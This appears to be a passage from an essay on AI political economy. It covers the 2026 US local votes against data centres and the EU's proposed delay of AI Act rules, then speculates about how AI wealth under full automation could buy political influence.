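On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry on 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centres entirely (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A Wisconsin measure will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.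 Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The one vote that went the industry's way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

Voters also punished officials. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, they removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data centre permits, but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction. She wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's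 electricity companies. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

Abbott's order is a good example of what Boix expects elections to do. A governor who had overseen the building boom used his legal power against it six weeks before an election, presumably because he feared losing. Ruddock points out that data centres were only one of many issues in these races. But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres as crucial or major when they chose a congressional candidate.

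Olson's point that people rarely organise over small, widely shared losses helps to explain why voters did so well here. Much of a data centre's noise and demand for water falls on one town, whose residents can easily meet and campaign together. Local ballot measures also let them decide themselves, so a company can't get its way by persuading five members of a council. Supporters of a tax on AI income would have neither advantage, because its benefits would be spread over the whole country and Congress would have to pass it.

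These refusals give voters less control over AI than the results suggest. A company that Piqua turns away can build in another state or country. State legislatures can usually override town bans, so the industry may lobby them next. A shortage of new data centres would probably also make existing ones more valuable, which would benefit the companies that already own the most. Most opponents want cheaper electricity and a quieter town. If a company offered to pay for its own power plant and lower everyone's bills, many of them might accept, and the town's veto would then have won it a share of the income but no say over the AI.

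### Delay in the European Union

Companies in the European Union have obtained a proposal to delay parts of the EU's AI Act without spending on elections as the American industry has. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. It could postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

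The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also worried that the EU would fall behind the United States and China. Many of the companies that asked for the pause use AI more than they sell it, so the proposed delay is poor evidence that AI wealth in particular buys influence. It fits better with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that competition between countries discourages governments from regulating. The Commission did not propose the same delay for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025, so the biggest AI developers gained less from the proposal than ordinary businesses did.

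The delay matters in the Acemoglu–Robinson model because political spending brings returns in every period it succeeds. A company that can't get a law repealed may still gain a lot by postponing it, especially if the company is growing fast and expects more influence later. A count of the laws passed wouldn't show this gain or the changes to New York's fines.

### If AI income were most of the economy's income

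The industry's defeats are less reassuring than they look because they happened in an economy that still needs workers and where people own every company involved. AI donors gave about $180 million before the election, equal to about 0.2% of the industry's roughly $100 billion in American revenue in the election year. If full automation raised that revenue to $15 trillion, about half of the country's current output, the same proportion would be $27 billion, more than the total spent on the 2024 federal elections.

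Such a sum might not buy proportionally more influence. Cryptocurrency companies spent $64 million, by White's count, to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in 2026, but Ohio elected him. Voters who already dislike an industry may like it even less after seeing many of its advertisements. But owners with $27 billion could also buy television stations, or pay for the research and legal advice that legislators rely on.

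The industry's opponents would change too. Labour unions helped resist the federal override, and their influence comes partly from members who pay dues out of their wages. Fear of losing jobs added to the anger at AI companies in 2026. People who had already lost their jobs might be angrier, or they might depend on payments funded by the same companies and be afraid to put that money at risk.

The industry's successes are weak evidence too, because legislators in 2026 had ordinary reasons to go easy on it. AI companies bring investment and construction jobs, which a governor might reasonably want without being under anyone's control. Full automation would eliminate those jobs, but it might also give legislatures a stronger reason to please the owners. Piqua can turn away a data centre because most of its residents earn taxable income in other ways. If nearly all income came from AI, a town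 or state that refused to host the machines could lose most of its revenue, much as Kuwait would if it refused to sell oil.
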